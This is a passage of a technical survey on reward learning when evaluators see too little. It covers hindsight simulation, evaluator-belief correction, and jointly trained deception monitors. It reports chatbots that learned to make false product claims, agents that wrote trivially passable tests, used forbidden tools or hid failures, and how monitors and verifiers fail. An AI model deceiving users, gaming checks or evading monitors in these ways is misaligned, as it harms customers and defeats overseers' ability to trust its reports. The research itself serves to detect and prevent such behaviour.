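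The developer's model covers the evaluator's if a fixed set of weights linearly converts the developer's feature strengths into the evaluator's. The same weights must work both for what happened and for what the evaluator believed. The developer doesn't need to find these weights, because the theorem only requires that they exist.

In a small example, a hand and a button are on a 2 × 2 grid. The evaluator wants the hand to press while it is on the button. They see the grid from below, so they can't tell the two rows apart, but they can see each press. They don't care how the scene is oriented, so their features are the same for rotated and mirrored versions of a scene. The developer counts each version separately, and knows only that all versions of a scene have the same reward and that only pressing earns any.

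The translation in this case adds up the counts for all versions of each scene. The developer's model therefore covers the evaluator's, and Lang and Forré show that it has no ambiguity. Without the assumption of equal rewards, it would be ambiguous, because the developer could add 1 to the reward for pressing beside the button in one scene and subtract 1 in its mirror image without changing the evaluator's feedback.

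### Using AI models as the feature set

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots. The developer gives a capable model the whole trajectory and uses its internal activations as the actual feature strengths. A second model, which should understand only as much as the evaluator does, receives what the evaluator saw, and its activations serve as the believed strengths. The developer fits a linear function from the second model's activations to the evaluator's feedback, then applies the same function to the first model's activations and trains the policy on the resulting scores.

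Interpretability research gives some reason to hope that a linear translation exists. Sparse autoencoders, for example, learn linear maps from a model's activations to features that people can understand. But the capable model must also represent what the evaluator missed, or the corrected score will leave it out too.

Lang and Forré suggest three ways to obtain the second model:

- **The same model with less information.** If the evaluator understands everything they see but doesn't see everything, the developer can use one model for both roles and simply show it less when fitting the reward.
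- **A prompt.** The developer can ask the model to think about the input like a typical human evaluator, or fine-tune it to do so.
- **An earlier version.** A checkpoint from earlier in training is less capable and might have the same blind spots as the evaluator.

The first option is close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only the evaluator's view during fitting and the whole trajectory afterwards. In the robot hand example, the evaluator's view is the video. If the model's activations represent "probably holding the ball", the fitted function links the evaluator's approval to holding the ball, so hovering earns no reward once the model receives the full state.

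However, the activations will also represent "hand in front of the camera and over the ball", which fits the feedback equally well. If the function relies on that feature, hovering scores as highly as before. The model of the evaluator is then incomplete, and the developer would need other videos in which one feature is present without the other.

Prompting has a different weakness, because a model can imitate a person's answers while its activations still contain what the person missed. Lang and Forré cite research in which researchers could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false. They also cite more encouraging work on Centaur, a model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments, whose activations could predict the brain activity of people doing the same task. The third option, an early checkpoint, may be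 worse than people at things they find easy and better at things they find hard.

The proposal also has the same problem with comparisons as Alice's stories, because activations don't normally add up to a constant total. How much this would matter in practice is an empirical question. The proposal assumes, too, that the capable model can read the entire trajectory, which may be unrealistic in a complex environment.

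Lang and Forré report no experiments. They suggest starting with synthetic evaluators whose beliefs are known, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity, and comparing the results with ordinary RLHF while varying how much the evaluator sees. They consider the second model the most precarious part of the proposal. It could be tested separately by training a sparse autoencoder on the capable model, prompting that model to think like an evaluator, and checking whether the features an evaluator would miss disappear from the model's activations.

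## Judging after the outcome is known

Correcting for an evaluator's belief requires a model of that belief. Developers can instead let evaluators see more before they judge, so that their feedback depends less on what they believe. Someone who rates a shopping assistant straight after a conversation has to guess whether the television it recommended will do what the assistant promised, but a week later they would know. To avoid the wait, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which uses a language model to simulate what happens after a conversation and shows the result to the evaluator before asking for feedback.

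### Why predictions make a bad reward

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, but the only television in the shop isn't 8K. Buying a suitable television at the lowest available price is worth 1, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1, and leaving is worth 0. If the chatbot truthfully says that the television isn't 8K, the customer leaves. If it falsely says that the television is 8K, the customer is 90% sure that it is and buys it. The customer then expects a utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, but gets −1.

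The foresight value is the utility that people expect, given what they believe after the conversation:

V_foresight = Σ B(s | conversation) U(s, choice).

Here s stands for the facts that decide how well a choice turns out, and the sum runs over all possible values of s. The conversation affects both what the customer chooses, which is the purpose of advice, and how well the customer expects that choice to turn out. A chatbot trained on foresight value can therefore raise its score by making customers more optimistic, even if their outcomes don't improve.

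The hindsight value keeps the customer's choice but replaces the customer's probabilities with a simulator's:

V_hindsight = Σ W(s) U(s, choice).

Liang and colleagues distinguish their problem from the one Lang and colleagues study because theirs concerns predictions about the future. In the shop example, the two problems are hard to tell apart. The television's resolution is already fixed, but the customer can't see it, so the foresight value is an observed return, and the chatbot that learns to lie about the resolution shows deceptive inflation.

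### Why the simulator can be wrong

The simulator forms its probabilities, W, without reading the conversation. If the simulator is a language model, the developer leaves the conversation out of its prompt. Suppose it wrongly gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K:

| Chatbot's claim | Customer's choice | True utility | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K | Buys | −1 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
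| It lacks 8K | Leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simulator overestimates the chance of 8K, but honesty still scores higher than lying. A lie persuasive enough to make the customer 99% sure of 8K would raise the foresight value to 0.98 but leave the hindsight value at −0.6. The lie's hindsight value is 2w − 1, where w is the simulator's probability that the television has 8K, so lying is rewarded only if w is above 50%.

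In practice, evaluators see one simulated outcome at a time, so the recorded preferences are averages of sigmoids, as with random observations. The distortion is small here. With β = 1, the fitted difference between the lie and the truth is −0.57 instead of −0.6.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on the environment and is outside the agent's control. Hindsight simulation comes close to this, since the chatbot can't change the simulated result of a given purchase. But the chatbot can still gain by changing the customer's beliefs, because they determine what the customer buys. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) goes further and proposes training an agent only on effects that don't pass through a "delicate" part of the state. If we treated the customer's beliefs as delicate,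 however, the chatbot would have no reason to inform the customer. Hindsight simulation removes the direct path from belief to rating but keeps the path through the purchase.

The separation isn't perfect, because evaluators read the conversation as well as the outcome. A charming chatbot may still get credit for its charm.

### Training shopping assistants

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots for three roles: shopping assistant, restaurant adviser and course adviser. Each role had ten categories, such as televisions or laptops. In each scenario the user chose among three options, each with a price and eight features that could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot saw the full table of features, while the user had to ask. The researchers varied whether the user could see prices and whether they cared about paying less.

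True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the chosen option did not meet the user's requirement. Otherwise it was

U = lowest price of any option that meets the requirement / price paid.

The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated the outcomes. As a customer, it consulted two chatbots, made a choice after each conversation, and then indicated which service it preferred. This produced 11,000 preference pairs for each role, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The researchers tested the results on 1,200 further scenarios.

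The customer gave feedback at one of three points. With immediate feedback, it judged the conversation and its own choice. With partial hindsight, it also learned something about the outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement. With full hindsight (the paper's "oracle" hindsight), it received all the outcome information. Liang and colleagues then trained the chatbots with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on a fitted reward model or with DPO.

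The results below are for Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant. Ratings are on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. Only unsuitable purchases have negative utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. With partial hindsight, both rose during training, and they matched most closely with full hindsight. The other two roles showed the same contrast between immediate feedback and hindsight.

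In one scenario, a customer wanted the cheapest television that could play 3D films. The table listed two that could, at $1,807 and $1,475, and a third, at $953, with its 3D capability unspecified. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that all three could play 3D films, and the customer bought the $953 one. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that the $953 television's 3D capability was unspecified and recommended the one at $1,475.

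*Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues' later paper measuring false claims by a shopping assistant, used the models trained here on immediate feedback. It also examined "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. With three other kinds of misleading language held fixed, paltering was associated with a drop in user utility of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 afterwards. The drop after RLHF was larger than the one for unsupported claims, which hardly changed. An evaluator who sees the purchase fail can mark the advice down without having to find the misleading sentence, which would pass a check for accuracy.

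Training only on shopping also affected performance on other tasks. On the hallucination tests in TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

None of these runs optimised the utility formula directly, so they don't show how much return hindsight training still loses. A utility of 0.18 is a large improvement on −0.71, but a customer who buys the cheapest suitable product gets 1.

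### How people rated the chatbots

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained with DPO, on 200 people recruited online. They used ten shopping scenarios and assigned ten people to each chatbot in each scenario. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the feature or the price, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, and buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

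| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The regret rate measures how often people returned what they had bought. It is not regret in the sense used elsewhere here.

A developer who looked only at the first ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart, although their true utilities differed by 0.59. First ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), but they did for the other chatbot.

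The study is good evidence that people failed to notice the false claims in these conversations. It is weaker evidence about how often the chatbots make such claims, because the researchers generated the replies in advance. Everyone who asked the same question in a given scenario and condition read the same reply, so the comparison covers only ten scenarios, however many people took part, but the significance tests treat the participants as independent. The purchases were hypothetical, and participants were paid a flat $1.10. Because they only evaluated finished models, the study doesn't show that feedback from real people with hindsight would train an equally good chatbot.

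### Simulated customers and simulated outcomes

Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten training scenarios to check whether their simulated customer behaved like a person. The majority's preference matched the simulated customer's in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since ten matches in a row would happen about 5% of the time even if the true rate were 74%. A majority vote also hides disagreement between individuals. The Llama 2 chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback got the equivalent of 4.9 out of 5 from simulated customers, while the Llama 3 version got 3.74 from people. This is some reason to suspect that simulated customers give higher ratings than people would, although the two chatbots are built on different models.

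Outcomes have to be simulated too, and a policy could learn to exploit the simulator's errors even if they don't depend on what the chatbot says. Suppose a shop has ten unsuitable televisions, and the simulator gives nine of them a 20% chance of being suitable and the tenth a 60% chance. Selling the tenth has a hindsight value of 0.2, which is higher than the value of telling the truth, so training favours recommending that television to everyone.

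Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by having Llama 2 simulate the outcomes of its own advice. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator, a difference small enough to be chance. This is encouraging, but the outcome simulated was whether a product has a listed feature, which is about the easiest kind to simulate. The simulator also only helped label a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy could not keep searching for the simulator's mistakes.

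Research on simulated users suggests that such a search would succeed. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often agree with a model's errors, and that a policy can learn to win their approval without completing the task. A practical test, used in *MIMESIS* (2026), is to evaluate a trained policy with simulated users that were not part of its training. The paper's 9-billion-parameter simulator was trained first on human conversations and then to show 13 realistic patterns of behaviour. Across eight environments, agents trained with this simulator outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, under all nine unseen user models, even though GPT-5.5 is the more capable general model. The same test would be useful for simulated outcomes.

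### Outcomes that come late or never

Some consequences appear only after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues prove that if an evaluator sees N steps of what really happens, the return difference behind their preferences is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 9 with no hindsight, 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A short simulation therefore guarantees little when later rewards matter almost as much as early ones. The bound doesn't cover errors in the simulation itself.

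Other outcomes stay hidden no matter how long the evaluator waits. In another of the paper's scenarios, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model and called it the only suitable option. The customer bought it, for a utility of 770 / 950 = 0.81, and would have been satisfied after learning that the racks did adjust. Partial hindsight doesn't include information about products the customer didn't buy, so it creates no incentive for the chatbot to mention the cheaper one.

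In the human study, people who left without buying received no new information before their second rating. A chatbot that talks people out of good purchases could therefore keep its rating, much as the booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments avoided bad feedback by discouraging trips. When the later evidence is the same whatever happened, the evaluator again judges by observed return.

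Waiting for real outcomes avoids simulation errors, but it is slow and the evidence is patchy. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot's answer, then prompts them again when they open a related email. Over two weeks, it recorded 182 conversations from eight people, 71 of which were rated both times, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them (p = 0.045). One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

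This weakly supports the claim that immediate ratings are too generous. Of the five measures, only trust changed significantly, and that change would not be significant after correcting for testing five measures. A related email also doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice or saw the result. Most of the conversations were about homework, and the researchers did not train a model on the revised ratings.

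### When outcomes should not count

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging an agent's steps by foresight rather than hindsight. Its method trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The forecast must not depend on what the step led to, because otherwise the agent can use early steps to corrupt the evidence that evaluators see later.

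In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but did much better on high-quality tests it had not seen. They also found that this kind of multi-step cheating can return when the overseer's approval depends on outcomes.

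The two recommendations suit different situations. A shopping chatbot can't change the television that arrives, so the outcome is good evidence about its advice. A coding agent that writes its own tests can change what the outcome looks like, so waiting for the test results leaves an evaluator no better informed. MONA doesn't solve the problem that hindsight addresses. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make the overseer expect good results, and that the method can't prevent single-step failures such as telling users what they want to hear.

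### A few good labels among many cheap ones

If full information is available but expensive, a developer can buy it for only some judgements. In principle, two fully observed logs were enough to settle the CUDA example, but how to divide a real budget is an empirical question. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied it on yes-or-no language tasks in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. A correct label cost a notional $1, and a label from a small, unreliable model cost $0.10. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three datasets.

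| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a small budget, buying only correct ones worked best on a large budget, and a mixture worked best in between. At $257, the best mixture had about nine cheap labels for each correct one, which split the money almost equally between the two kinds. Cheap labels helped at first, but once the model had learned most of what it could from them, each further dollar improved it more when spent on correct labels. Putting two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy by up to 5 points at no extra cost.

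More capable models needed fewer correct labels. On a test of general knowledge, 1,024 labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with about ten labels. Mallen and Belrose conclude that these models had mostly learned the answers already and that the labels only had to show which task to perform.

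These numbers don't transfer directly to evaluators who see too little. The imperfect labels came from a model with limited ability, whose mistakes are probably more varied than those of people who all watch the robot hand from the same angle. A strong model can partly correct for scattered errors, but a consistent error is hard to distinguish from the task itself. The experiments also trained classifiers without then optimizing a policy against them, so there was no pressure toward inputs that the classifiers got wrong.

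The developer can also tell the model how good each judgement is. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, described the evaluator in every training prompt and, after training, asked the model to respond as if to a better evaluator than any in training. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B checked users' answers to one-digit additions. It received a reward s, between 0.5 and 1.5, for agreeing with a wrong answer and a reward of 1 for correcting it. When each training prompt had a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was, and the label was set to 0% at test time, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% when it had trained without labels. Random labels did not help (47.6%). The 21.6% is an average over nine runs, and the model learned to use the label in six of them. Training also included evaluators with s below 1, who gave a higher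 reward for correction than for agreement, so the model did not have to work out honest behaviour from bad feedback alone.

### Asking the model what it knows

The policy often has information that the evaluator lacks, so the easiest source of evidence to use might be the policy itself. Getting a model to report the information it has, when people can't check the answer, is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Harris and colleagues explain that training a model to answer questions could produce a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. Feedback can't separate the two on questions that evaluators judge correctly, because both give the same answers. They differ when the robot only appears to be holding the ball, where the direct translator answers that it isn't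 holding it and the human simulator answers that it is. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tests extraction methods on models trained to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they know it. The most effective methods wrote the beginning of the model's reply and let the model complete it, which often revealed the secret. The researchers could measure success because they had planted the secret, but an evaluator who can't see whether the robot grasped the ball has no known answer to check against.

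## Training a monitor alongside the policy

When an evaluator has no time to read the record a policy leaves of its work, a second model, the monitor, can read it instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor together with the policy in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. The policy still receives the observed reward, minus a penalty if the monitor finds evidence of deception and a third model, the verifier, confirms it.

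### The game

Each round has four steps:

1. The policy produces a trajectory, τ. The evaluator sees only the observation o = O(τ) and gives a reward, R_obs(o).
2. The monitor reads the whole trajectory as well as o. Its output, k, is either an accusation or a report that there is no issue.
3. The verifier, which stays fixed throughout training, checks k against the trajectory and gives it a score, V(τ, o, k).
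4. The monitor earns V, and the policy loses λV, where λ now sets the size of the penalty.

The average payoffs are therefore

J_monitor = E[V(τ, o, k)]

J_policy = E[R_obs(o) − λV(τ, o, k)].

A perfect verifier would give c for a correct accusation, 0 for a correct report of no issue, and −c for everything else, including missed deception and invented accusations.

In equilibrium, the monitor gives the highest-scoring output for every possible trajectory, and the policy cannot increase its payoff by changing its behaviour. The monitor has to be right even about trajectories the policy never produces, because otherwise the policy could switch to a kind of deception that the monitor would miss. Li and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium. Once we fix the monitor's best output for each trajectory, the penalty depends only on the trajectory, so finding the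 policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

### How large the penalty has to be

An equilibrium is faithful if the monitor is always right and the policy never deceives. Suppose the verifier is perfect and some policy with the highest true return, π*, is honest. Then every equilibrium is faithful if, for every deceptive policy π,

λ E[max V] > (J_obs(π) − J(π)) − (J_obs(π*) − J(π*)).

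The left side is the expected penalty for π when the monitor performs as well as it can. The right side is how much more the evaluator overrates π than π*. Without this gap, a worse policy could not look better than π*.

In the CUDA example with p = 0.5, r = 1 and h = 0.5, the observed return is 1.5 higher than the true return for the hidden attempt and equal to it for the open attempt. Suppose the monitor can prove deception only when a hidden attempt fails, which happens half the time. The expected penalty is then 0.5λc, so the condition requires λc > 3. But λc > 2 would be enough to deter hiding, because hiding raises the observed return by only 1. The condition is stricter because the proof doesn't count the 0.5 of true return that hiding loses.

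The theorem guarantees honesty but not a high true return. When the CUDA installation is unlikely to work and the evaluator is suspicious of silent logs, an open attempt looks better to the evaluator than stopping. Neither is deceptive, so the monitor has nothing to report, and training still leads to the open attempt. The game therefore doesn't prevent overjustification, and it may also miss some deceptive inflation. An agent that skips NumPy without saying so would probably escape a penalty, because the verifier's instructions are to reject accusations that are only about unfinished or poor work.

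### How much verifier error the theory allows

Suppose that under perfect scoring, a correct output scores at least c higher than an incorrect one. Let ε be the largest difference, on any input, between the verifier's average score and the perfect score. Li and colleagues prove that the monitor stays faithful if ε < c/2. Errors can lower the correct output's score by at most ε and raise the incorrect output's score by at most ε, so the gap is still at least c − 2ε, which is positive.

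For example, suppose c = 1 and the trajectory is honest. With ε = 0.4, a correct report of no issue could score as low as −0.4, but an invented accusation could score at most −0.6. With ε = 0.6, the correct report could score −0.6 and the invented accusation −0.4, in which case the monitor would learn to make false accusations.

Deterring the policy from deception requires a second condition, because the monitor's errors can also lower the penalty for deception and penalize honesty. In the CUDA example with c = 1, an ε of 0.2 could shrink the difference in expected penalty between hiding and not hiding from 0.5λ to 0.1λ, so λ would have to exceed 15 instead of 3 to meet the condition. At ε = 0.25 the difference could disappear, and no λ would be large enough, even though the monitor would still be faithful.

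### Why the monitor learns faster than the policy

To find the equilibrium, one works backwards, finding the best monitor first and then the best policy for that monitor. Language models can't try every possible accusation, so Li and colleagues approximate this by letting the monitor learn faster than the policy. In each round, the policy produces a batch of trajectories, and they update the monitor on this batch several times while keeping the policy fixed. The updated monitor then judges the same trajectories again, and they update the policy once. If the policy learned faster, a new kind of deception could earn full reward for many updates before the monitor learned to report it.

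They prove that this process converges to an equilibrium if, among other assumptions, the monitor's learning always settles on one best response to the current policy. They acknowledge that convergence in practice remains an open problem.

In the experiments, an accusation consists of a quotation of the suspicious behaviour, a quotation of the evidence, and one sentence explaining how the evidence shows a problem. The verifier first uses string matching to reject any accusation whose quotations don't appear in the record. Qwen3-8B then reasons about whether the quotations support the explanation and picks one of five scores from −1 to 1. A negative score penalises the monitor but doesn't reward the policy.

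Li and colleagues state that when task rewards lie between 0 and 1, any λ above 1 cancels whatever the policy gains by deception, but this is true only for accusations that score 1. When the monitor describes a real problem imprecisely, its accusation scores 0.5, and λ must be above 2 to cancel a gain of 1.

### Three tasks

The experiments used three tasks:

- **Role-playing.** The agent plays a professional, such as an accountant, whose private work log records a mistake or deliberate misconduct. A client who knows only the consequences asks what happened. A reward model scores the answer for helpfulness and safety.
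- **SearchQA.** The agent answers factual questions using web search and earns a reward for a correct answer. It also has a lookup tool that returns the correct answer, but the documentation forbids its use for this task.
- **WebShop.** The agent buys a product in a simulated shop and earns a reward for matching the customer's request. Two tools make this much easier, but the documentation reserves both for human analysts.

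In SearchQA and WebShop, "compliant success" means completing the task without a forbidden tool. In role-playing, GPT-5.6 Sol rated how deceptive the answers were, and its ratings agreed with those of human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples.

The agents were Gemma-3-4B-IT, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, normally with a monitor built on the same model. For SearchQA and WebShop, the methods meant to reduce deception started from agents that had already been through plain reinforcement learning, so they had to remove an established habit. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

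| Training | Role-playing: deception | SearchQA: forbidden tool used | SearchQA: compliant success | WebShop: forbidden calls per episode | WebShop: compliant success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0.1% | 33.2% | 1.38 | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 1.16 | 0.0% |
| Task reward and general safety training | 18.1% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 1.09 | 0.0% |
| Agent monitors its own reasoning | 73.7% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 1.10 | 0.0% |
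| Fixed monitor, verdict only | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% | 0.04 | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor with verifier | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% | 0.01 | 80.5% |
| Full method | 7.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% | 0.00 | 85.9% |
| Full method, weaker monitor | 5.6% | 0.0% | 47.8% | 0.00 | 85.2% |

If the true return in SearchQA is 1 for a correct answer reached without the forbidden tool and 0 otherwise, J is the rate of compliant success. Training on the task reward alone lowered J from 0.332 to 0, while the full method raised it to 0.474.

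The table doesn't show how much regret remains, because no policy was trained directly on this true return. Training one would have been easy, since the forbidden calls appear in the log and a simple rule could penalise them. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) defines such a reward as task success minus λ times the number of tool calls that break a fixed policy. For known forbidden tools, a trained monitor might have no advantage over a rule. Its advantage should be larger in role-playing, where no simple rule can recognise a misleading answer.

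Li and colleagues write that training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% in all tasks, but their table supports this only for SearchQA. In role-playing, deception fell from 69.0% to 30.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 80.9% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B, but rose from 88.3% to 93.4% for Gemma. In WebShop, forbidden calls per episode fell for all three models, although compliant success stayed at or near zero.

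The role-playing reward model probably explains the fall for Qwen3-8B. The reward model received the whole transcript, including the private log, so it could reward confessions, and the confession rate rose from 30.9% to 87.2%. This task therefore tests a reward model that has access to the evidence but doesn't always judge it well.

### Does updating the monitor matter?

The fixed monitor with a verifier is the full method without monitor updates, so comparing the two isolates their effect.

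| Agent | Role-playing: deception, fixed → updated | SearchQA: compliant success, fixed → updated | WebShop: compliant success, fixed → updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 60.4% → 6.3% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 0.0% → 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4% → 9.4% | 0.0% → 46.8% | 14.1% → 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.6% → 7.2% | 37.6% → 47.4% | 80.5% → 85.9% |

Updating the monitor helped in all nine comparisons, usually by a lot. The exception is WebShop with Qwen3-8B, where the fixed monitor did nearly as well and the reported margins overlap. In role-playing, the same agent was far more deceptive with the fixed monitor than with no monitor, so a penalty from a poor monitor can be worse than no penalty.

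Fixed monitors also became less effective during training. With the verdict-only monitor, deception in role-playing and use of the forbidden tool in SearchQA both fell at first and then rose sharply.

In the last row of the main table, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct monitored the Qwen3-8B agent. It caught less deception early on and needed more updates, but the final results were about the same. This is encouraging for overseeing agents more capable than their monitors. However, the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, so the result shows only that the model searching for problems can be weaker than the agent.

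### What the verifier contributed

The next table shows what happened in SearchQA when Li and colleagues removed parts of the verifier or built it on a smaller model.

| Verifier | Valid accusations rejected | Invalid outputs approved | Estimated ε/c | Compliant success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 1.9% | 0.18 | 46.8% |
| Full, Qwen3-4B | 20.0% | 0.8% | 0.40 | 42.3% |
| Full, Gemma-3-4B-IT | 24.3% | 6.9% | 0.49 | 41.1% |
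| Without the test of whether evidence supports the explanation | 9.0% | 4.3% | 0.18 | 41.1% |
| Without string matching | 2.5% | 50.6% | 1.01 | 0.0% |
| Without reasoning | 87.1% | 0.0% | 1.74 | 0.0% |

The method worked whenever the estimated error was below c/2 and failed completely when it was above. This fits the theory but doesn't confirm that the theorem's condition held, because ε in the theorem is the worst error on any input, while the estimate uses average error rates. The estimate is twice the larger of the two averages, since a valid accusation that the verifier rejects scores −c instead of c. An average rejection rate of 8.8% meets the condition if every valid accusation has an 8.8% chance of rejection, but not if the verifier always rejects one particular kind.

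A consistent error of that sort is dangerous if the policy can reach the misjudged behaviour. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training against a verifier that overrated such a behaviour lowered the true reward from 0.731 to 0.667, while the verifier's score was 0.940. Training the same starting policy on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average.

### Evidence from other groups

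The method is only weeks old and apparently has no independent replication. The closest earlier test of the same design is *RLAC* (2025), which trains a generator together with a critic that points to a likely mistake. An external validator then checks whether the mistake is real. In programming, the critic proposes test cases. When the critic stayed fixed, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a trained critic stayed above 39%. Training the critic only slightly increased the share of final programs that passed a standard benchmark, from 92.1% to 93.3%.

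The same paper trained models to write short biographies. Replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones left factual precision at 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. With a working validator, the fixed critic gave slightly higher precision than the trained one (0.825 compared with 0.817), but only because the generator wrote less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts with the fixed critic and 21.6 with the trained one. Having a reliable validator therefore made more difference than having an adaptive critic.

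*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied fixed monitors, using Qwen3-4B and ten runs per setting. A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it worked during training, and random errors did less harm than systematic ones. The paper explains the effect of monitors with random errors by comparing the average rewards for cheating and for honest attempts, a comparison much like Li and colleagues' penalty condition. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, the average reward on a programming task was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

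Two of their findings suggest caution about the full method. Larger penalties suppressed cheating better but also gave the policy more reason to avoid detection, so raising λ is less safe in practice than in the theory. When one judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training, the accuracy of three judges not used in training also fell, by 30% to 34%. The verifier in Li and colleagues' method never changes, so it could lose accuracy in the same way while the monitor adapts.

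Other work gives mixed evidence on whether monitors need updating. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found that a frozen critic's feedback became less useful as the policy improved. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), all the monitors in the training loss had stopped flagging known examples of cheating by step 720. But when monitors adjusted the reward instead, cheating stayed near zero in all three runs. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) also reports good results from an auditor whose training ends before policy training begins.

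*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the largest application, in which the team trained coding agents on real software repositories. Unit tests check only the final code, so the team added a monitor that reads the agent's actions, and updated the monitor between rounds of training. The team also filtered out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. Across three benchmarks, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share they solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures combine the effects of the monitor and the filter.

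### Evidence nobody read and evidence nobody recorded

All these monitors can help only when the record contains evidence that the evaluator didn't inspect. For example, in the booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, the failed tool call was in the record, but the user couldn't see it.

Training a monitor can't replace evidence that was never recorded. Suppose the monitor watches the same video of the robot hand as the evaluator. Grasping the ball and hovering look identical in that video, so both receive the same average penalty. The penalty only lowers their shared score, so trying to grasp the ball can't become the single best policy.

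*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows a similar limit for training on automatically checked answers. A monitor may have every prompt, response and verdict from training, and anything calculated from them, and still be unable to identify which accepted answers are correct. It needs evidence of correctness from outside that record. The *RLAC* validator has such evidence for biographies because it checks facts against Wikipedia, and hindsight feedback has it because it is given after the outcome.

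The CUDA agent falls between these cases. If the record includes its commands, a monitor can quote the part that discards error messages. But the messages no longer exist, so the monitor may be able to show that the agent was ready to hide a failure, but not that a failure occurred.

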